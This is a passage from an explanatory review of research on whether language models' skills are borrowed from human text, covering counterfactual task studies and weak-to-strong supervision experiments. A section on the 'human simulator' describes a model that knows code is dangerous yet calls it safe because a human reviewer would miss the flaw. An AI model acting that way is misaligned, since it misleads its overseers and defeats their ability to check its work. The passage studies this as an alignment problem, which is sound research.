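The chess model that struggled after random openings was partly imitating weak human players. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the vision transformer also failed, though they had no human players to imitate. So failure on an unfamiliar case does not by itself show that a model's skill came from people. The particular mistake is better evidence, and here it suggests the skill was not borrowed, since a competent human player would have seen the danger to the ring.

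We also can't infer from the win rates whether self-play makes a program more or less fragile than learning from human examples would. The adversaries searched for KataGo's worst weaknesses, while the random chess openings were not designed to defeat anyone. A fair comparison would require training similar Go programs with and without human games and then attacking both in the same way. Neither study of the cyclic attack did this.

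## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

DeepMind could train a Go program without human games, but nobody can train a language model without human text, so researchers change the task instead. They replace the version people usually write about with a rarer one that requires the same reasoning, and measure how far the model's score falls. They have done this with sums, ciphers, school maths problems and moral vignettes.

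### Adding in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 7 plus 5 makes one nine with three left over. You write 3, carry 1, and get 63. The steps are the same in both bases, so a model that has learned them in a general form should do about equally well in either. A model that has only absorbed many base-10 sums will tend to answer 62 even in base 9.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each base and told it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The gap of 59.6 points has two parts:

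gap = advantage from familiarity + everything else that makes the altered version harder

If the second part is not negative, familiarity accounts for at most 59.6 points. The true figure may be much lower. GPT-4 might have misunderstood the instruction, for instance, so the researchers also asked it which number follows a given number in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding could explain some of the roughly 60-point gap but not all of it. Another possible factor is that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average.

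Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the base-9 score to 88.4%, leaving a gap of only 11.5 points. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so GPT-4 could already carry out most of the procedure when shown how. Much of the original gap arose because the earlier prompt didn't bring out this ability.

The limit applies only to the advantage of one version over the other. People write about base 9 too, and a model may well have learned the general rule for carrying from a textbook. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

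### Between reasoning and reciting

Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks of this kind. These are some of GPT-4's scores with step-by-step prompting:

| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
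| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Locating objects on a map | North and south swap | 98% | 71% |
| Completing a set in a card game | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% |

The chess result looks most like recitation. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 barely beat that, even though it could name the squares where the swapped pieces started. On most other tasks it did much better than chance. Random guesses at two-digit sums would almost never be right, so 39% is hard to explain without some ability to add in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that models both recite and reason, in proportions that vary with the task.

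They also see signs of memorization in longer sums. On four-digit numbers, GPT-4 still scored 83.4% in base 10, but only 14.6% in base 9. Yet the training data can hardly have contained most of the 81 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. A better explanation might be that GPT-4 had a real procedure for addition but could run it reliably only in the base most common in its training data.

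People would presumably show a gap too, since most adults have never added in base 9 and would make mistakes at first. Wu and colleagues suppose that people would catch up with enough time, but they didn't test any. So these gaps show that GPT-4 relied on familiarity, but not that it did so more than a person does.

### When only the answer changes

A model may do worse on an altered task simply because the task is harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and varying how ordinary the correct answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested models both on altered tasks and on unaltered tasks with more and less ordinary answers.

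Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed with 7/5 and 31.

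The researchers then varied only the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. Within each task, the instructions and steps were identical, so the difficulty of an unusual rule can't explain these differences.

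Pretraining can explain why a model decodes ordinary English more accurately than other text. A model trained to predict human text leans towards a plausible sentence whenever the decoding is uncertain, which corrects slips when the message is ordinary English and introduces errors when it isn't. People also guess words from context, so this tendency doesn't mean that the model did no decoding. But it is a specific effect of training on human text, in a task where what people usually write should make no difference.

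A year later the same team tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model mostly did as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. It still did worse on rare tasks when the material was harder, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. It also remained more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

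### Five small kiwis

School maths problems are a more practical test, because developers had long used a set called GSM8K to show that their models could reason. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In further versions they added clauses that made the problem longer, or a detail that had no bearing on the answer. They tested 25 models, including these four:

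| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. The smaller models lost several points, perhaps because some of the original questions were in their training data. Critics argued that these drops were not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that under the critics' assumptions they aren't. The extra clauses lowered scores more, but they also added steps, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity.

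The irrelevant details made all of these models much less accurate. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on many similar problems in which such a remark required subtraction. If so, the models had learned from the habits of people who write school problems, who rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need. A pupil could learn the same thing, and the researchers had no pupils' scores for comparison. Some of the added details are also ambiguous. One question asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview wrongly left out the donated items, but a careful reader might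 wonder why the question mentions donations.

Examples helped less here than in base 9. Mirzadeh and colleagues placed eight solved versions of the same problem before the test question, all without the extra detail. Most models did no better, although a few weaker ones improved considerably.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles, partly because of a pattern in scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while models did worse. The older questions may have been in the models' training data. Unlike the other studies, this comparison includes human scores.

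In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks and began to fail at about eight. The accuracy of other reasoning models also fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

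Claude did much worse at River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. It failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If so, the worse result would suggest that Claude relies on reciting solutions, but the puzzles also differ in other ways that might explain it.

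Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments measured something other than reasoning. The study counted models' failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Small errors also accumulate over long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. Solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes roughly 2,550 tokens, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each token would finish correctly in only 8% of attempts. Models also sometimes cut their answers short, writing that the pattern continues.

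Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. They replied that, with eight disks, the model typically made its first wrong move at around move 40, long before it ran out of space. A steady rate of careless slips doesn't explain the results well either. One slip in every 40 moves would spoil about half of all 31-move solutions, and Claude got nearly all of those right, so the error rate evidently rose on the larger puzzles.

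Later tests supported one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reported failures at seven or eight disks, even though no answers were cut off. On River Crossing, the number of possible solutions mattered more than the size of the puzzle. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

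Lawsen's other evidence was a small test in which several models wrote a correct program for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This shows that they could produce the method in a compact form, but the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have recited. Carrying out hundreds of moves is harder to recite, but it mostly tests reliability over a long task, which many people would also fail. The puzzle was a poor choice for separating reasoning from recitation because its solution is so well known.

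### Puzzles built to be new

Another approach is to invent tasks that nobody has written about. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the first two versions, the solver works out the rule behind a few example grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both by playing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a move from passive intelligence to adapting on the fly.

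Models have now largely solved these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The teams had time to build systems for this kind of puzzle, so the format was familiar even though the individual rules were new.

ARC-AGI-3 gives clearer evidence about general-purpose models, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it selects. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter.

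The harness greatly affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did poorly on these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to memory. When the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense older material, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Those settings contain no hints about the games. The model had scored poorly at first mostly because it forgot what it had already tried, not because it couldn't cope with novelty.

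A more elaborate harness can contribute more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside an agent system called AVO. The 100% is the whole system's score, and some of it may come from the designers' ideas about how to explore an unfamiliar game. The results with simpler setups are still very hard to explain as pure recitation, since the models had to work out the rules themselves.

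### Which failures remain

Some of the older failures have gone. In 2024, GPT-4o could already solve school problems with new numbers, and o1-preview could handle rare versions of simple tasks. But no one seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on the base-9 sums, the problems with irrelevant details or the longer Hanoi puzzles, and scores from 2023 to 2025 are a poor guide to how those models would do.

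The nearest recent equivalent, *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), compared models' accuracy on original and altered tables of facts. An altered table might list Lyon as the capital of France, so that a model can answer correctly only by using the table. GPT-5.4-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was just as accurate on altered tables when it only had to look up a single entry. Its accuracy fell by 10 points when it had to combine entries, and by 19 when the chain of reasoning was longer. The gaps were smaller for stronger models but didn't disappear.

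This experiment is better controlled than the base 9 one because both versions of each question use the same wording and steps, so length and formatting should affect them equally. The most likely explanation is that the model increasingly falls back on facts it learned in training as the reasoning gets longer. People may do this too, but it is still a problem for anyone using a model to analyse surprising data.

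Questions without a fixed answer are harder still. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models on open-ended questions about what would happen if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but both were far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences, than on the rest.

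## The first weak-to-strong experiments

The people who built the altered tasks knew the right answers, but nobody reliably knows the right answers to a beyond-human task. Anyone training a model for one therefore has to use labels that are often wrong. A model that fits those labels perfectly will repeat their mistakes, as the doctor's imitator did with the rare illness. But a model that learned a lot in pretraining might fit them imperfectly and end up more accurate than the people who supplied them.

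Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their motivating example is a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, or even whether it did what the user wanted. The researchers had no such model to experiment on, so they recreated the gap in ability by having a small language model, in place of the human raters, label examples for a much larger one. They had the correct answers, so they could measure how much the large model outperformed the small one.

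### Three training runs and one measure

The researchers first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, usually for half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled the rest. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's score, called the ceiling, estimates how well the large model can do the task under perfect supervision.

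The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, and 1 if it did as well as the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels.

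PGR doesn't depend on how high the ceiling is. Scores of 90%, 93% and 95% also give 0.6. Since the correct labels for most of the tasks came from people, even a perfect PGR would only mean that the student matched a model trained on good human labels.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general design and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

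### Good results on language, poor ones on ratings

For the language tasks, the team turned 22 standard datasets into yes-or-no questions on topics such as science, common sense, ethics and the tone of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was tiny compared with the student, and often above 50% for the largest students.

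In chess, the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so these models already had some skill at chess, and the bad labels suppressed part of it.

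The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers human raters preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. The researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy, and did not train another model to score well on them. This task is the closest of the three to how developers use human judgment, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They had no explanation for why PGR was so much lower than on the language tasks.

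EleutherAI, a group that researches open models, repeated the language experiments with an eight-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. So the basic effect does not depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to improve these results by making the student trust its own opinion more. Their confidence loss changes the answer that training pushes the student towards:

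target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The supervisor's label is a probability, and the student's verdict is its own current probability rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's verdict, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards true. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training reinforces the student's disagreement with the supervisor.

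In the hardest language setting, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2.

The method did not work on the ChatGPT ratings, and it made smaller students slightly worse. EleutherAI found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Part of the method is also hard to use outside simple classification, on tasks such as choosing a chess move or writing an essay, where the answer isn't "yes" or "no". It sets the rounding cutoff so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which relies on knowing that about half the answers should be "yes".

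A more basic limitation is that the confidence loss strengthens the student's existing predictions, whether or not they are correct. That helps when the student is mostly right where it differs from its supervisor, as it evidently was on the language tasks. But if the student had picked up a common misconception from its pretraining text, the loss would make the misconception harder to correct. EleutherAI noted a similar danger in a related method, which has a student relabel its own training data. After many rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern was most natural to it, even one unrelated to the task.

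### Bootstrapping in small steps

The chess students did well only when the supervisor was close to them in size, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which closes a large gap in stages. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, with two intermediate models before the final student. This substantially improved chess results, especially for the largest students.

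Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened. This had not happened in the other two settings, so there was less to gain from shorter steps between models. Bootstrapping also needs each model to correct more of its supervisor's errors than it passes on, and in reward modelling the students corrected very few.

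Extra training before the weak labels did help with the ratings. The researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and answers, without showing it which answers the raters preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. But some of those answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned good judgment from the text.

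### Drawing out what the student already knew

The weak supervisor is very unlikely to have taught GPT-4 any science. Burns and colleagues argue that the gain came from elicitation, with the student mostly learning from the supervisor's labels which of its existing abilities to use. Their prompting results support this. Given five correctly labelled examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as models fine-tuned on correct labels, which suggests that the knowledge was already there and fairly easy to elicit.

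They also used linear probes like those that located pieces inside the chess models. Probes trained to read the correct answers from a base model's final layer averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained new probes on correct ones, the probes reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model.

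EleutherAI compares this to weighing evidence against prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, because the crude rules fit every label, including the wrong ones. But pretraining has made the true pattern far more natural for the student, so it would take many labels for the student to learn the crude rules instead.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training examples). These students were learning to imitate their supervisor, whereas ordinary overfitting comes from memorizing particular examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the final PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about five in reward modelling. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which nobody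 would have on a task beyond human ability.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with a supervisor that was right 60% of the time on 60% of the questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

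### Which mistakes a student learns

How easily a student can predict its supervisor's mistakes matters as much as how many there are. Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions, using linear classifiers in place of full models. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its judgments exactly and improved little on them. In another, the labels were wrong equally often but at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels. These cases correspond to the doctor's fixed misreading and lapses, respectively.

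The team then varied the supervisor's errors on the language tasks while keeping its accuracy the same. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, students began copying the errors much sooner than with a real weak model's mistakes. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

Real supervisors tend to be wrong about hard cases. To see what happens when good supervision covers only easy ones, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

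### The human simulator

A model can fit human labels by working out the right answer or by predicting what a person would say. Both give the same answer where people are right, so we can't tell from those labels which one the model is doing. Where people are wrong, training penalises the model less for predicting what they would say.

Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this problem in 2022 in theoretical work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check. A model that learns to borrow human judgment, giving the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer, is known as a human simulator. It might know that a piece of code is dangerous, yet call it safe because a human reviewer would have missed the flaw.

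The students in these experiments partly simulated the weak models, since they copied some of the weak models' errors and copied more the longer they trained. But they differ from the case Christiano and colleagues had in mind, because their pretraining had not taught them to predict small language models' answers.

### What disagreement guarantees

The experiments suggest that a student improves by disagreeing with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between the predictions of f and g. Then

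D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

If the supervisor's average squared error is 10 and the average squared difference between its predictions and the student's is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The student therefore improves on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

The proof is geometric. It treats each possible predictor as a point, with D as the squared distance between points. The predictors that the student can learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the region, and the region is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor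 to the truth is then at least the sum of the student's squared distances to each.

The region is convex if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer, as in the experiments with probes. Fine-tuning a whole network doesn't generally satisfy this condition. The result also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's predictions, which in principle requires unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version, with some extra error terms, that allows for limited data and a true function slightly outside the set the student can represent. In their tests on artificial data, molecules, essay scores and French reviews, the student's gain over the supervisor was usually close to the disagreement between them.

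The formula depends mostly on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a model with a good internal representation supervised one with a poor one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. Disagreement is easy to measure without correct labels, but on a beyond-human task nobody could check whether the student could represent the truth. The formula therefore can't establish that a disagreeing student is right. The error terms can matter too. For some of the molecule experiments, the simple formula gave a maximum error below zero, which is impossible for a squared error.

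Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with the cross-entropy penalty and partly relaxed the need for a convex region. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits on how well the student can do, which depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Training for too long on the supervisor's labels also makes the student worse, which matches what Burns and colleagues saw during training.

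### Pretraining or filtered noise?

Charikar and colleagues assume that the student has a better representation. If that representation comes from pretraining, a student with little pretraining should gain nothing from weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two open models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had saved hundreds of copies during pretraining. Each copy learned to predict which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a one-billion-parameter model.

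Copies from early in pretraining, about the first 15 of 154 for Pythia, did not beat the supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off. Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes weak-to-strong generalization possible. The result fits that view, though the earliest copies may have failed only because they were not yet stronger than their supervisor. They also found that students did better when a linear probe could read the right answers from the pretrained model. That is less informative than it sounds, because the student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model, and so nearly the same thing as the probe.

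*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of elicitation. It represents a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining narrows the search to a much smaller subspace, and the supervisor's labels then identify the right direction within it. In the paper's simulation, the full space had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128, and the amount of training needed depended on the smaller number. The student also retained what it had learned about a related task, which ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels tended to overwrite.

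This gives a precise account of how labels can bring out a skill that they are far too poor to teach. But the theorem applies to small two-layer networks, and it doesn't fully explain the original result. The supervisor's own error limits how closely the student is guaranteed to match the right direction. Awano and Suzuki's student surpasses its supervisor by learning the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks, whereas the students of Burns and colleagues were more accurate than their supervisors on the supervisors' own task.

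*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even if it starts with no advantage. In the simplest case, both are linear models of the same kind, trained in the same way, and the student sees only the supervisor's predictions. The student still does better on average if the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the supervisor's errors. In between, the limited data can filter out more of the error than of the useful signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to experiments on language models in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually removed the student's lead.

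So a positive PGR doesn't prove hidden knowledge, because some of the gain may come from filtering out noise, as when the most common chess move won the vote. Filtering probably can't account for most of the gain on the language tasks, since the largest models could already do many of them from a short prompt. It could more plausibly account for most of the gain in reward modelling, where PGR was only about 10%.

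### Answers that people had already written

Burns and colleagues named two weaknesses in their comparison with superhuman models. One is pretraining leakage, because the students' pretraining data probably included human answers to many of the tasks. A large enough sample of web text will contain simple science questions with their answers, or at least close variants. The researchers expect this leakage to make their results too optimistic.

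Because of leakage, a student with a high PGR may still be borrowing human judgment. In the worked example, the student's 12-point gain, from 60% to 72%, did not come from the supervisor, but it may well have come from the people who wrote the student's pretraining text. The student would then have replaced a poor source of judgment with a better one. This is almost unavoidable on the four datasets of moral questions, since their "correct" labels are human verdicts. On a beyond-human task, the pretraining text would contain no reliable human answers for weak labels to draw out. The knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, such as patterns in recorded data or training against a checker, and Burns and colleagues suspect that it would be harder to elicit.

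They tested this on a small scale with photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks already trained on images with DINO, a method that uses no category labels. The researchers trained only a final linear layer for each student, using AlexNet's labels.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
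| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although they were pretrained without labels. They must have learned to group similar images during pretraining, and AlexNet's labels, despite many errors, were enough to attach names to the groups. This is the best evidence in the study that weak labels can elicit something other than human answers. But people recognize objects easily, and the categories are human ones. Knowledge beyond human understanding might not fall so neatly into groups that people have names for.

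### Imitating people may be easier

The other weakness of the experiments is that the students were bad at imitating their supervisors. A small language model makes odd mistakes that few people have written about. Pretraining text is full of human mistakes, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor will say, including when the supervisor is wrong. That would make it easy for the model to learn to be a human simulator, a problem Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency.

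"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested an extreme case in which copying the supervisor required no skill. Every question included the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". On average, performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped considerably on several tasks.

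The effect is presumably smaller in practice, since a real model would not be given the human answer in the question. Still, Maia could often predict the exact blunder a chess player would make, and a large language model has been trained on far more human error than Maia was. If the student can predict its supervisor that well, fitting the labels would give it only the supervisor's judgment.

Both weaknesses arise because the models learn from human writing. On the language tasks, that writing probably gave the students correct answers that their supervisors lacked. On a task beyond human ability, it would no longer supply the answers, but it would still teach the model how people get things wrong. A high PGR on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to how much ability human labels would elicit on questions that people cannot answer. Burns and colleagues proposed, as one check, having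 third graders supervise the strongest models, so that the mistakes in the labels would at least be human.

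## Weak supervision under shift and beyond human accuracy

In OpenAI's experiments, the weak supervisor labelled examples from the same dataset it had trained on. People supervising a model on a new kind of problem would not have that advantage. For example, a radiologist who moves to a hospital with different scanners may misread images more often than usual, and a model trained on those readings would learn from worse labels.

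Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues simulated this with photographs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). As in one of OpenAI's tests, the supervisor was AlexNet and the student was a newer network pretrained with DINO. AlexNet had learned from clear photographs, but it labelled photographs altered in one of 19 ways, such as by blur, noise or fog. The student trained on these labels and was then tested on photographs altered in the same way.

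| Photographs | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56% | 64% | 74% |
| Altered colour saturation | 46% | 60% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 38% | 53% | 10% |
| Fog | 14% | 47% | 2% |
| Impulse noise | 4% | 37% | −2% |
| Glass blur | 11% | 31% | −9% |

A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. When Jeon and colleagues averaged these results with those from a second experiment, which used retrained versions of AlexNet, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 alterations.

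Trained on correct labels, the student recognized 47% of the foggy photographs, but training on AlexNet's labels brought out almost none of that ability. The number of wrong labels doesn't fully explain this, because a network can learn to read digits from labels that are 80% wrong if the errors are random. AlexNet's errors on foggy photographs are probably more regular. For instance, it may mistake many different blurred objects for the same thing, and a student can learn that mistake.

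People handle fog and blur far better than AlexNet does, so the size of the drop is a poor predictor of how well human supervisors would do. But the experiment shows that a good PGR on familiar cases can disappear on unfamiliar ones.

### Deciding which supervisor to believe

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. In the main experiments, these were copies of one model trained from different random starting settings. Their accuracy was nearly the same on familiar images but varied much more on unfamiliar ones. RAVEN is designed to identify the better supervisors without using correct labels.

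The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on every example, with a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as its target. The weights θᵢ add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with the student. The penalty that determines the weights is roughly

Σ θᵢ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = −(average of log q(supervisor i's answer))

and q is the probability the student gives to that answer. The penalty falls when weight moves to the supervisor whose answers the student already finds most probable. That supervisor then has more influence on the student, which affects the next adjustment of the weights.

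This is circular, and a badly trained student could favour whichever supervisor shared its mistakes. Starting with examples the supervisors agree on is meant to prevent that. In practice, the most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight. But Jeon and colleagues' explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined answer is already close to the best supervisor's. If all the supervisors misread a rare illness in the same way, the agreed examples will contain that mistake, and RAVEN cannot detect it.

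| Task | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Best alternative | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from new cameras, hospitals or periods | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 51.5% | 81.2% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Harmless answers, with supervisors trained to judge helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

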